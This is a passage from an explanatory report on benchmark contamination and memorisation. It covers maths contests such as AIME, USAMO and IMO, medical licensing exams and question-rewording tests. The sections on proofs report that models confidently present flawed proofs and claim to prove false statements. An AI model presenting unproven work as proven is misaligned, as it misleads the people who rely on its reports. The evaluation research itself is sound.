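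Treating ten answers to each of 30 questions as 300 separate results would shrink the interval in the contest example from ±18 to about ±6 and wrongly make the 10-point drop look significant. A similar problem arises when an exam asks several questions about one passage or one patient, because a model that misunderstands the case may get all of them wrong. On DROP, a reading test of this kind, Miller found that allowing for these groups tripled the standard error. Such mistakes may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

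A control model corrects for difficulty but adds chance errors of its own. If its results on individual questions are unrelated to those of the tested model, and it scores about as well, the interval in the contest example widens from ±18 to about ±25. The interval is narrower if the two models tend to miss the same questions, because some of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. Pooling several new exams is a more reliable way to narrow it.

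The interval also accounts only for chance variation. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1's success on forecasting tasks from before and after its cutoff. The success rate fell from 74.4% to 72.8%, a drop of 1.6 points with an interval from −5.3 to +8.5. The paper warns against treating 8.5 points as the most that contamination could have added, because the two groups of tasks also differed in the number of research papers involved and possibly in difficulty. The comparison doesn't adjust for these differences, so they could hide a larger effect.

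### When there are too few new questions

Researchers often report a large set of results on material from before a model's training cutoff, then add a small sample from after it as a check. If the scores look similar, they conclude that memorisation was not a problem. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) call this practice "invalid" in *The Memorization Problem*, a finance paper about language models' economic forecasts. They point out that when the new sample is small, a model with real skill and a model with undetected memorisation will usually both show no significant drop. A small sample can easily miss a gap of 5 to 10 points.

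Adding more old questions helps little, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the new ones. In the contest example, unlimited old questions would narrow the interval only from ±18 to about ±14. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that post-cutoff data should be the main result if there are enough of them to be informative. That advice also suits exams. A score of 90% on 430 new questions has an interval of about ±3 points, and it estimates what the model can do on unseen questions without the old exam.

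Their own post-cutoff samples are small too, and they say the tests are not definitive. For example, they asked GPT-4o for the US unemployment rate in each month. Its answers were on the correct side of 4% for 99% of the months before its cutoff, but for only 9 of the 17 months after it. Chance can't plausibly explain a fall that large, even with 17 observations. Some of the fall may have occurred because the later months were harder to get right, since the actual rate stayed close to 4%.

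A small sample can reveal a very large drop or rule one out. If a model gets 27 out of 30 on both the old and the new contest, the interval for the drop runs from −15 to +15 points. A drop of 30 points is then very unlikely, but a drop of 10 is not. It would be invalid to conclude from this that there was no memorisation, but a study isn't invalid if it reports the interval and claims no more than the interval supports. To argue that memorisation made no important difference, an evaluator should decide beforehand how large a drop would matter and then show that the whole interval lies below it.

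Sometimes there are no new questions to compare with the old ones. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 67 cases from audiology textbooks published between 2020 and 2023. They called a date-based test "uninformative" because all the cases were older than the models' cutoffs. They also did not test whether the models could recite the cases.

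They argued instead from the pattern of mistakes. The models did badly at reading hearing-test results, with serious errors in 35% of their answers according to an automated grader, although a model that remembered the textbook should have found this easy. On 16 cases chosen because models had struggled with them, the models made serious errors in 81% of these readings, while two human audiologists did so in 3%. This is good evidence that the models were not simply reproducing the textbooks' readings of those cases. It is much weaker evidence about their treatment recommendations, which scored about 90 out of 100 on the full set, because a model could have remembered the usual advice for a case without remembering the numbers on the chart. Only a test on cases published after the cutoff could show how well the models would have done without that help.

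## How did models do on new mathematics contests?

School mathematics contests make good replacement exams. The organisers write new problems every year and vet them for originality, so few of them should already be in a model's training data. The date contestants first saw the problems is public. Hundreds or thousands of students sit each paper, and their results show whether one edition was harder than the last. In many contests each answer is a single number or expression, which a computer can mark.

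Most of the evidence comes from three American contests for high-school students. The AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination) has two papers of 15 short-answer problems each, and students must do well on it to reach the national olympiad. The HMMT (Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament) also has short-answer problems, but they are harder. The USAMO (USA Mathematical Olympiad) is the national olympiad, with six problems over two days that require full proofs.

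### How MathArena tests models

The MathArena project is based at ETH Zurich and at INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia. It tests models between a few hours and a few days after a contest ends. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports results for more than 50 models on seven competitions from 2025, with 162 problems in total. In theory, a developer could add the new problems to a commercial model before the tests, but the researchers think the risk is minimal because current training takes much longer.

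The researchers copy the problems from the official papers and check them by hand. Each model answers every problem four times, using the settings its developer recommends, and its score is the average. A program checks whether each final answer is mathematically equal to the official one. Another language model also marks the answers, and the researchers review any case where it disagrees with the program. This care is necessary because marking a single problem wrongly on a 30-problem contest can change a score by three points. For proofs, two human experts mark each solution without knowing which model wrote it.

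MathArena also runs newer models on contests that are already over, and its leaderboard flags these results. A model certainly hadn't seen a contest's problems only if it was released before the contest. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, dates the two 2025 AIME exams to February 6 and February 12. The first four models in the table below were out by then.

| Model | First released | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2025 |
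|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 11.7% | 5.8% |
| o1 (medium effort) | December 2024 | 81.7% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 70.0% | 41.7% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | January 2025 | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | August 2025 | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 84.2% | 67.5% |
| Top 1% of human contestants | | 84.4% | 66.8% |

A model released after a contest may not have seen the problems in training, because its training data can end many months before its release. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data runs to July 2025, after AIME 2025 was held, so its 84% on that contest is much weaker evidence of skill than the 87% scored by o3-mini, an OpenAI model released a week before the first AIME 2025 exam.

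o3-mini did about as well as the top 1% of human contestants on both contests, and it can't have memorised the answers to problems that nobody had published. GPT-4o, which came out less than a year earlier, solved almost nothing. The big improvement came with reasoning models such as o1, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Balunovic and colleagues say that they were the first to show, in February 2025, that such models' results on old contests carried over well to new ones. That still leaves room for the old results to have been somewhat too high.

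### AIME 2024 against AIME 2025

By 2025 many developers were quoting scores on AIME 2024, whose problems had been online for a year. Balunovic and colleagues plotted each model's AIME 2024 score against its AIME 2025 score. To adjust for difficulty, they drew a line pairing the 2024 and 2025 scores of human contestants at the same quantile. A model above the line did better on the 2024 exam than expected from its 2025 score.

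Most models were 10 to 20 points above the line on AIME, and Balunovic and colleagues conclude that AIME 2024 is significantly contaminated. By the formula for the post-cutoff drop, a model that solves 70% of new problems and scores 15 points higher on old ones can recall the answers to half of the old problems. The models were much closer to the line on HMMT, which the researchers attribute to HMMT being less prominent, so its problems are less likely to be in training data.

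The contrast between AIME and HMMT is stronger evidence because HMMT is harder. Recalling answers would raise a model's score more on a contest where it can solve fewer problems unaided. In 2025, o3-mini missed 13% of the AIME problems and 33% of the HMMT problems. If it could recall the same share of the answers to both 2024 contests, it should have been more than twice as far above the line on HMMT.

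The clearest outlier was QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. It beat its expected AIME 2024 score by "nearly 60%", which the researchers call a sign of extreme contamination. They may mean 60 percentage points, since the chart shows scores, or 60% of the expected score. The model solved only 33% of the AIME 2025 problems, so if the two editions were about equally hard for people, its 2024 score would be more than 90% on the first reading and about 53% on the second. Chance could explain a gap of 20 points on two sets of 30 problems, but not a gap of 60. There is also separate evidence of contamination in the Qwen family, because some of its models can complete problems from MATH-500, an older test, after seeing only the first part.

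### Other explanations for the gap

Ten to 20 percentage points on the AIME is three to six problems. If a model solves 85% of one edition and 70% of the other, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±21 points when the model answers each problem once, and somewhat narrower when it answers each problem four times. A 15-point gap for a single model could therefore easily be due to chance.

The published intervals make the scores look more certain than they are. Balunovic and colleagues give a margin of ±3.9 points for GPT-5's 95% on AIME 2025, which treats four answers to each of 30 problems as 120 independent results. Counting each problem once gives ±7.8 points, and a correct margin would lie between the two. They also drew 100 answers per problem from four models and found that the average of four answers was fairly stable. This suggests that luck in the answers has little effect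 on the scores, but it doesn't test the effect of which problems were set.

Most of the models could be above the line by chance, because they were all tested on the same 60 problems. If the 2024 edition happened to include a few more problems that suit models better than people, nearly every model would land above the line, so the fifty results are not independent evidence.

Models and people find different problems hard. The models' average scores were 69% in number theory, 65% in algebra, 56% in geometry and 49% in combinatorics (problems about counting and arranging things). Models often solved geometry problems by setting up coordinates and working through the algebra, which few students would have time for in an exam. But a different mix of topics probably can't explain the whole gap. Replacing five number theory problems with five combinatorics problems would lower the average model's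 score by only about three points. Differences within a topic could matter more, for example if one edition had several geometry problems that are easy to solve with coordinates.

Developers might also have raised their AIME 2024 scores without training on the problems. Suppose a company trains ten equally able versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on AIME 2024. That score was partly luck, which won't carry over to the 2025 edition. Balunovic and colleagues also count this as contamination, though it involves no memorised answers. Selecting versions this way would also fit their HMMT result, because developers are less likely to choose a version by its score on a contest that few people quote.

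A control model that had seen neither edition could help separate these explanations. GPT-4o should meet that condition because its stated training cutoff is in late 2023, but it solves only 12% of the problems, so its results are a poor guide to models that solve 80%.

Exposure probably did raise many AIME 2024 scores. Solutions were easy to find online, the gap was in the expected direction, and it was smaller on a less publicised contest. It is far less certain how much of the 10 to 20 point gap came from memorised answers.

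### Problems that were already online

A new contest can include problems that have appeared before. Balunovic and colleagues used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. They list similar questions for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and one HMMT problem, mostly from question-and-answer sites such as Mathematics Stack Exchange and Quora.

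Some of the matches are very close. The first AIME problem asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and someone had already asked on Quora in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Since 9(b + 7) is 56 more than 9b + 7, b + 7 must divide 56. The only such bases above 9 are 21 and 49, so the answer is 70. A model that recalled a solution to the Quora question would have had little left to work out.

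Other matches help a model less. The sixth problem and the earlier question are both about a circle inside a trapezoid with two equal sides, but the area and radius are different. A model could reuse the method but would get the problem wrong if it repeated the old answer.

The researchers say that these are mostly easier problems and that they don't affect the overall results. The problem numbers support the first claim, since AIME papers get harder as they go on. Six of the eight problems are among the first seven on their paper, and the other two are both number 10.

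Their second point holds for the best models but is less certain for weak ones. If a model would solve 95% of these eight problems unaided, recalling all the answers would add only about one percentage point to its score on the whole contest. A model that would solve half of them could gain 13 percentage points. The matches don't explain why models did better on AIME 2024, because they could only raise the 2025 scores and make the gap between the editions look smaller than it should. Similar problems were presumably online before earlier editions too, in which case the two effects partly cancel.

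### Proofs at the 2025 olympiad

Success on the AIME did not at first carry over to writing proofs. In *Proof or Bluff* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues from the MathArena team gave six leading models the USAMO problems within hours of the contest on March 19 and 20, 2025. Human experts marked the proofs, and no model got more than 5% of the marks.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus saw this as a correction to earlier claims about models' mathematical skill. In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated* (2025), they stress that there was virtually no chance of data leakage (their term for test material getting into the training data). They worried most about how the models failed. Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models confidently presented proofs with large gaps or outright errors.

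The result is good evidence of how well those models could write proofs, but it isn't evidence that leakage explained their high scores elsewhere. One of the six models, o3-mini, had scored 87% on AIME 2025 only weeks earlier, when those problems were just as new, so leakage can't explain the difference between its two scores. The USAMO problems are harder and require proofs, whereas the AIME asks only for a number, which a model can often find by spotting a pattern or trying many cases without being able to prove it is right. A comparison with an older USAMO would have been a fairer test of leakage.

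Some critics thought the test understated the models' ability. The economist Kevin Bryan suggested that better prompts would have produced better proofs. Davis and Marcus accepted that prompts can help, but replied that anyone who claims they would have helped here should demonstrate it, and that human contestants don't need encouragement to think hard. The AI researcher Lucas Nestler posted a proof by o3 that seemed to contradict the results, but Davis and Marcus found that the proof was invalid.

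A different objection held up better. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* describes an argument its author made at the time of the contest, that o3-mini and similar models already had much of what they needed to solve many of the problems and could get there with minor improvements. By May, Google's Deep Think had solved one of the problems he had in mind. He thought its results that year realised potential that already existed.

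### The 2026 olympiad

The next USAMO took place on March 21 and 22, 2026. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published that April, the exam came after the model's training data cutoff. The model scored 97.6%, averaged over ten attempts at each problem, at maximum effort and without tools. The claim about the cutoff is plausible, since Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since February 24. But Anthropic tested the finished version, and doesn't say when that version was last trained.

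Language models marked these proofs, which makes the exact score less certain. Following MathArena's method, Anthropic had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite every proof in a neutral style. Three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview itself) then marked each proof against a set scheme, and the lowest mark counted. Anthropic concedes that its two models might have been biased in Mythos Preview's favour, but notes that Gemini found no fault with 58 of the 60 solutions.

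Gemini's approval is weaker evidence than it seems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena team, compares marks from single models with final, human-reviewed marks. Opus 4.6's proofs had a reviewed score of 47.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone would have given them 66.1% and Opus 4.6 alone 58.9%, while GPT-5.4 matched the human reviewers. Two of Anthropic's three markers were therefore lenient in MathArena's test.

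Taking the lowest mark corrects for much of this. Opus 4.6 scored 42.3% under Anthropic's own procedure, almost five points below MathArena's 47.0%. The panel was, if anything, slightly strict with Opus 4.6, so there is little reason to think that lenient marking produced most of Mythos Preview's 55-point lead over it.

MathArena's own results are similar. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% after human review and GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, whereas the best model released before USAMO 2025 scored just under 5% on that contest. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that proof contests are too small to rank models reliably, and with six problems the difference between 97.6% and 98.2% isn't meaningful. But the rise from 5% to almost full marks in one year is too large to put down to the small number of problems. The 2026 problems may have been easier, but that can't account for much of the rise, since several other recent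 models scored only around half marks on them.

If Mythos Preview's stated cutoff is right, memorised answers can't explain its result. Practice on old olympiad problems probably helped, as it does for human contestants.

Models' scores have risen, but models still claim to have proved things they haven't, the habit that worried Davis and Marcus. MathArena tests for this by altering true statements from new research papers to make them false, then asking models to prove them. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof 72% of the time, but every other model did far worse, many of them below 20%.

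### Official marking and perfect scores

In two contests at the end of 2025, the organisers' juries marked the models' work. For the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, MathArena submitted six sets of solutions, and the jury knew that language models had written them. The best set, from a DeepSeek model used with a system that generates and checks proofs, earned 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants. In the other contest, the Miklós Schweitzer competition, the jury marked a model's entry without knowing that a model had written it.

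Scores also rose on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which has six problems worth 7 points each. On the 2025 IMO, Balunovic and colleagues found that GPT-5 averaged 16 of the 42 points, three short of a bronze medal. The model wrote 32 proofs for each problem and picked the best in a knockout tournament that it judged itself. One of the human markers looked at some of the unselected proofs and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without this step. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35 points each that summer.

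A year later, dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, got full marks at the July 2026 olympiad in Shanghai by solving all six problems, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to the Ukrainian news report *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026). Only 7 of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

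Leakage was unlikely because companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and they had to submit their solutions by a deadline. RedNote says that the rules banned human help and that the olympiad's organisers marked the work. InternetUA also describes an informal test in which the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI and reported 42 points for each. That result is weaker evidence because InternetUA doesn't say who marked the proofs.

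### When new contests become too easy

*Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026. It calls such contests saturated, meaning that their scores no longer distinguish the leading models. Comparing these scores with those from older contests also shows little about memorisation in those models, because recalled answers could add at most about three points on an equally hard older contest. Comparing old and new editions is still useful for weaker models.

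MathArena has responded with harder tests. In August 2025 it compiled Apex, a set of 12 contest problems that none of the leading models it tried could solve. By May 2026 the best score on it was 80%. But the problems come from contests held between January and August 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them, and part of the improvement could be recall. The monthly sets of questions from new research papers avoid most of that risk. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on the sets for January to April 2026, with web search switched off because the answers are in the published papers.

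## How did models do on new medical and other professional exams?

Models score well on medical licensing exams, which, unlike mathematics contests, mostly test what candidates know and how they apply it to a described patient. Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) pooled 120 results from 41 studies in *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*. GPT-3.5 averaged 56%, GPT-4 83%, GPT-4o 89% and o1 95%, although o1's average comes from only two results. The researchers judged the quality of each study by its source of questions, prompts, answer key and consistency across models, and rated none as having a high risk of bias. They didn't consider whether the questions might have been in the models' training data.

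### What an overlap with training text shows

There was good reason to consider contamination. MedQA is a widely used set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, and *BioMedLM* (2024) says the 1,273 questions in its test set came from the web. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma, an open collection of training text, for eight-word runs from each question. They found matches for 99.21% of the test set, or all but about ten questions. For MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, they found matches for 34%.

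A match of eight words is weak evidence that the training text contains the whole question. Many licensing questions end with "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?", and the first eight words of that sentence appear on many web pages. If the search required only one matching run, it would have flagged almost any question with a stock ending. This could also explain MedMCQA's lower figure, since its questions usually ask for a single fact and contain fewer runs of eight words. A match also doesn't show that the answer was on the same page, or that any commercial model trained on that page. Gallifant and colleagues used Dolma only as a proxy for internet text.

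Their own results show that overlap between exam questions and training text can add little to a model's score. OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on Dolma, scored 31% on MedQA, where guessing among four options would give 25%. A larger model might have retained more from the same text.

Other checks of MedQA give very different contamination rates. *MedPsy* (2026), which presents a family of small medical models, reports that 0.24% of the test, or about three questions, is contaminated. The result depends on which text the researchers search and what they count as a match.

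Two other studies tested the models' memory directly. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024) hid a wrong answer option in MedQA questions and asked GPT-4 and Llama 3 to guess it. GPT-4 succeeded on about 6% of the questions and Llama 3 on about 3%. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) showed newer models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best models did so for about a quarter of the questions in MedQA and two similar tests. Some of these reconstructions may have been guesses from distinctive options, and a failure doesn't show that the model hadn't seen the question.

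MedQA's questions are probably in many models' training data, but these checks don't show how much that raised any model's score. New exams are a better way to measure the effect.

### Japan's 2019 and 2025 exams

*Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* compares four models on the 2019 and 2025 editions of Japan's national medical exam, which had 393 and 400 questions after exclusions. Overall scores ranged from 95.6% (Grok-4) to 97.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), and no model's score differed significantly between the two years.

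The table below adds up the study's counts of correct answers for each year. The last column adjusts for difficulty by giving easy, moderate and difficult questions the same weights in both exams, because the 2025 exam was easier for students. In 2025, 60% of the questions were answered correctly by at least 90% of students, compared with 51% in 2019.

| Model | Stated cutoff | 2019 exam | 2025 exam | Drop in points (95% interval) | Adjusted drop |
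|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 96.4% | 96.3% | 0.2 (−2.4 to 2.8) | 0.4 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | 95.2% | 96.0% | −0.8 (−3.7 to 2.0) | −0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 98.0% | 96.5% | 1.5 (−0.8 to 3.7) | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 95.9% | 96.3% | −0.3 (−3.0 to 2.4) | 0.0 |

Only Gemini's score dropped enough to be interesting, and the drop could easily be due to chance. The results aren't enough to tell whether Gemini recalled none of the 2019 answers or a large share of them. But a model that scores 96.5% on the new exam can gain at most 3.5 percentage points from memorised answers on an equally hard old one.

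The study infers from the 2025 exam's official release on April 28, 2025 that none of the four models had prior access to it. But candidates took the exam in February and could discuss it online from then on, so the training data for Claude Opus 4.1, which has a March cutoff, could include some of that discussion.

The claim is safer for the other three models, whose cutoffs came before the exam. Even so, a model's training data may extend past the "knowledge cutoff" date quoted in the study, and all four models came out after the official release. Web search is another possible leak. The researchers switched it off for three of the models but could only instruct Grok-4 not to search, because it had no such switch.

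There is no sign that contamination affected the scores much. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 both got 385 of the 400 questions right in 2025, although GPT-5's stated training cutoff was about five months before the exam. The models also made mistakes that someone working from an answer key would not make. In 31 cases across both exams, a model picked the correct option but also picked a second one when the question allowed only one answer.

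### German exams with restricted access

Cirkel and colleagues used exams that were harder to find online. The institute that sets Germany's medical exams gave them 7,485 questions from 24 exams held between 2019 and 2024. Half were first state exams, which students take after their second year, and half were second state exams, taken after the fifth year. The institute doesn't publish past questions openly on the web, but students can practise on them through paid services that license them.

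The best models scored close to full marks on questions without images. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.6% on the first exam and 98.9% on the second, while students averaged 71% and 75%.

Three open-weight models had stated cutoffs between the spring 2024 sitting, in March and April, and the autumn sitting in October. The table shows how their scores on questions without images changed from spring to autumn. A negative number means the model did worse on the autumn exam, which came after its stated cutoff.

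| Model | Stated cutoff | First exam, change in points (95% interval) | Second exam, change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | June 2024 | −0.22 (−4.32 to 3.79) | −1.03 (−6.14 to 4.04) |
| gpt-oss 120B | June 2024 | −0.14 (−3.57 to 3.21) | −3.35 (−7.24 to 0.14) |
| Gemma 3 | August 2024 | −0.86 (−7.84 to 6.08) | −2.80 (−9.66 to 4.01) |

Five of the six intervals comfortably include zero, but the one for gpt-oss 120B on the second exam only just reaches it, so Cirkel and colleagues overstate the result when they write that all six "comfortably include zero". Taken alone, the gpt-oss 120B result would be a reasonable ground for suspecting contamination.

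The control models make gpt-oss 120B's 3.35-point drop much less suspicious. GPT-5.4 could have seen both exams, since its cutoff was August 2025, yet it scored 3.76 points lower on the autumn one. Subtracting that fall gives gpt-oss 120B an adjusted drop of −0.41 points, meaning it fell slightly less than GPT-5.4. The most likely explanation is that the autumn exam was harder for models.

The control figure is inconsistent with other scores that Cirkel and colleagues report, though. Without image questions, GPT-5.4's scores on the 12 second exams ranged from 96.54% to 100%, so no two of them can differ by 3.76 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reported fall of 2.26 points is also too large for its range of 98.10% to 100%. Perhaps the differences reported for these two models include image questions.

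Claude Opus 4.6's fall of 2.62 points does fit its range, and using it as the control gives gpt-oss 120B an adjusted drop of 0.73 points, which is still much smaller than the uncertainty. A harder exam should also lower gpt-oss 120B's score by more points than Claude's, because gpt-oss 120B averaged 94% on the second exam and Claude averaged 98%.

This comparison could miss a good deal of memorisation. The spring exam was only two or three months old in June 2024, and most copies were behind a paywall, so the gpt-oss models may not have been trained on it. If they weren't, equal scores would be weak evidence about whether they had memorised exams from 2019 or 2020, which had years to spread.

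Cirkel and colleagues therefore also checked whether the models did better on older sittings. They correlated each model's scores with the order of the 12 sittings, so a correlation of −1 would mean that scores fell steadily from the oldest sitting to the newest. The correlations ranged from −0.59 to 0.36 on the first exam and from −0.34 to 0.32 on the second, with no consistent direction.

The correlation of −0.59 was for GPT-5.4, and contamination would produce a negative correlation. But GPT-5.4's scores on those exams ranged only from 98.9% to 100%, a difference of about three questions. Testing 13 models on two exams also gave 26 correlations, and one of that size could easily occur by chance.

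Neither check can rule out that the models were trained on paraphrased exam questions from study notes or other educational sites, as Cirkel and colleagues acknowledge. But the results make it unlikely that memorising the original questions accounts for much of the models' scores.

### Questions that researchers wrote themselves

Researchers can also write a new exam themselves instead of waiting for one. Newton, Summers and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can ChatGPT-4o Really Pass Medical Science Exams?* to test the common advice that teachers can stop students cheating with ChatGPT by setting new questions. Critics had suggested that ChatGPT was only repeating sample papers from its training data.

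The team first tested GPT-4o on two public sample papers. It got 93 or 94 of the 100 questions right on the UK paper (the article gives both figures) and 107 of 119, or 90%, on the US one. The team then rewrote the UK paper three times, changing as much of the wording as possible while testing the same knowledge. GPT-4o scored 93%, 91% and 95% on these versions. On a set of 27 US questions, about half with pictures, it got 20 right in the original form and 23, 19 and 23 in the three rewritten versions.

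Finally, the team wrote 62 questions that weren't based on any existing ones, and GPT-4o answered 60 correctly (97%, with a 95% interval of about 89% to 99%). It can't have memorised answers to unpublished questions, so it could do well on this kind of exam without having seen the answers.

The comparison with the sample papers is less certain because no students sat the new questions. The writers aimed for a similar style and difficulty, but slightly easier new questions could hide a small benefit from the models' exposure to the old ones.

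A different choice of questions could easily have changed the study's result. The team also wrote 14 questions in two forms, one with the answer options written out and one with the options shown as letters on a picture, such as a brain with its regions labelled A to H. GPT-4o got 13 right in the first form but only 2 in the second, because it couldn't read the labels. If the team had added the 14 picture questions to its 62 new ones, GPT-4o's score would have fallen from 97% to 82%, which would have looked like evidence that it had memorised the sample papers.

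Changes in difficulty can also hide contamination. *PersianMedQA* (2025) tested models on Iranian medical residency exams and found steady scores on those from 2023 and 2024, which were newer than most of the models' training data. The paper treats this as strong evidence that the questions were not in the training data. But it attributes a dip in scores on the 2020 and 2021 exams to harder questions during the pandemic. If difficulty could lower scores in those years, an easier exam in 2023 or 2024 could have hidden a drop that would have revealed contamination.

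Searching the web for the questions helps only a little in detecting contamination. The PersianMedQA team searched for fewer than 50 of its questions and found few exact matches. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found limited exposure of questions from one Polish exam and none from another, and notes that the questions are much easier to find than their answers. Such a search covers what is on the open web today, which may differ from what a developer collected two years earlier.

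### Economics and other professions

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) avoids the problem of dates by keeping its economics exam private. Akimitsu wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with a single correct answer that takes several steps to derive. He publishes the design and results but shares the problems only with researchers who agree not to republish them or train models on them.

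The 38 models he tested averaged 58.7%, with scores from 27.4% to 83.4%. If the problems have stayed private, none of these scores includes memorised answers. The difference between this average and the 96% on the Japanese exam shouldn't be attributed to contamination, because the economics problems require long derivations instead of a choice between options, and the 38 models include weak ones. There is no older public edition to compare the scores with, so the test measures ability on new problems but can't show how much exposure raises a score.

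In his main experiment, Akimitsu added an irrelevant passage to each problem without changing the answer, and accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points. The models had never seen the original problems, so a drop of that size can occur without any memorised answers. This matters because people often suspect memorisation when a model answers a familiar question wrongly after a small change.

*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) covers many more professions, but does not use a real exam. The researchers used an automated process to write 480 multiple-choice questions about 116 occupations, based on documents from regulators, licensing bodies and professional associations. Without web access, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62% and GPT-5.4 scored 60%. The frontier models correctly answered close to 80% of the questions for healthcare practitioners, but only around 40% of those about office and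 administrative work.

The questions were new, but the documents behind them were public, so a model may have read the relevant rule in training without having seen a question about it. A test of professional knowledge should reward that kind of learning. The scores are low partly because Krishnan and colleagues kept only questions that weren't trivial. Results for a single occupation mean little, since each has only about four questions. GPT-5.4 got none of the actuary questions right, for instance, but that is too small a sample to judge how well it would do on actuarial questions in general.

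### Unseen questions of a familiar type

Memorised answers can't explain why recent models do so well on medical licensing exams. They score about 96% on a Japanese exam that most of them can't have seen, and the scores on the German exams don't depend on whether an exam was published before or after the training cutoff. A model with these results has the knowledge that such exams test and can apply it to new cases of the same kind.

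The model may have acquired much of that ability from practice questions. MedQA, for example, includes 10,178 training questions, which developers are allowed to use. Newton and colleagues point out that a medical curriculum has a core of essential knowledge and that there are a limited number of ways to ask about it. A new exam is therefore bound to include some questions that closely resemble old ones. Searching for earlier versions of the new questions, as MathArena did for AIME 2025, would show how common this is.

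It is less clear how much such practice helps with other kinds of questions. The paper *soft contamination*, which studies near-duplicates of test questions in training data, calls the resulting improvement "shallow" because it usually doesn't carry over to related benchmarks. If the same is true of medical practice questions, a model could do very well on every new edition of a licensing exam but less well on medical questions in another form.

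Nananukul and Kejriwal tested one such change by removing the answer options from 2,576 medical exam questions. The average score of 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because a question that asks for the best of several options may have other defensible answers without the list. Students would presumably lose marks too, but the study has no human results.

The two models specialised in medicine lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options. But two general models lost the most on the newest of the three tests, so the evidence for that explanation is mixed.

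The drop is also evidence against one kind of memorisation, because a model that remembered a question and the wording of its answer wouldn't need to see the options. The tested model could still have remembered enough to find one of the four options familiar.

Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar weakness on questions with images. On the first German exam, it scored 99.3% on questions without images and 82.5% on questions with them, while students' average fell only from 71% to 64%. All of these questions came from the same restricted exams, so the near-perfect text score is a poor guide to how the model would do when a problem includes a patient's X-ray or tissue sample.

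## What does rewording a test show?

Many widely used tests never get a new edition. GSM8K, for example, is a fixed set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. To check whether a model has memorised a test like this, evaluators can change the questions and see whether the score falls. Consider this problem:

*Maya buys 4 boxes of 6 pens and gives away 5 pens. How many pens does she have left? (A) 14 (B) 19 (C) 24 (D) 29*

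The answer is 19, option B. The table shows five ways to change the problem, from the mildest to the strongest.

| Change | New version | Correct answer | What a memory of the original still provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Pens come in boxes of 6. After buying 4 boxes, Maya gives 5 pens to friends. How many does she keep? | 19 (B) | The answer, its letter and the method |
| Reordered options | The original question with (A) 29 (B) 14 (C) 19 (D) 24 | 19 (now C) | The answer and the method, but the wrong letter |
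| New names and numbers | Omar buys 7 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 9 pencils. How many pencils does he have left? | 47 | The method |
| Changed condition | Maya buys 4 boxes of 6 pens and gives away 5 times as many pens as she keeps. How many pens does she have left? | 4 | A method that now gives the wrong answer, 19 |
| New matching problem | Cinema tickets cost £8 each. Sam buys 3 and pays with a £50 note. How much change does he get? | £26 | Only general practice |

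A model that works from the content of a question should do equally well on a paraphrase, so *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) treats a changed answer as a sign that the model relied on the wording. According to *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), reordering the options tests whether a model chooses an option by its content or by its label and position.

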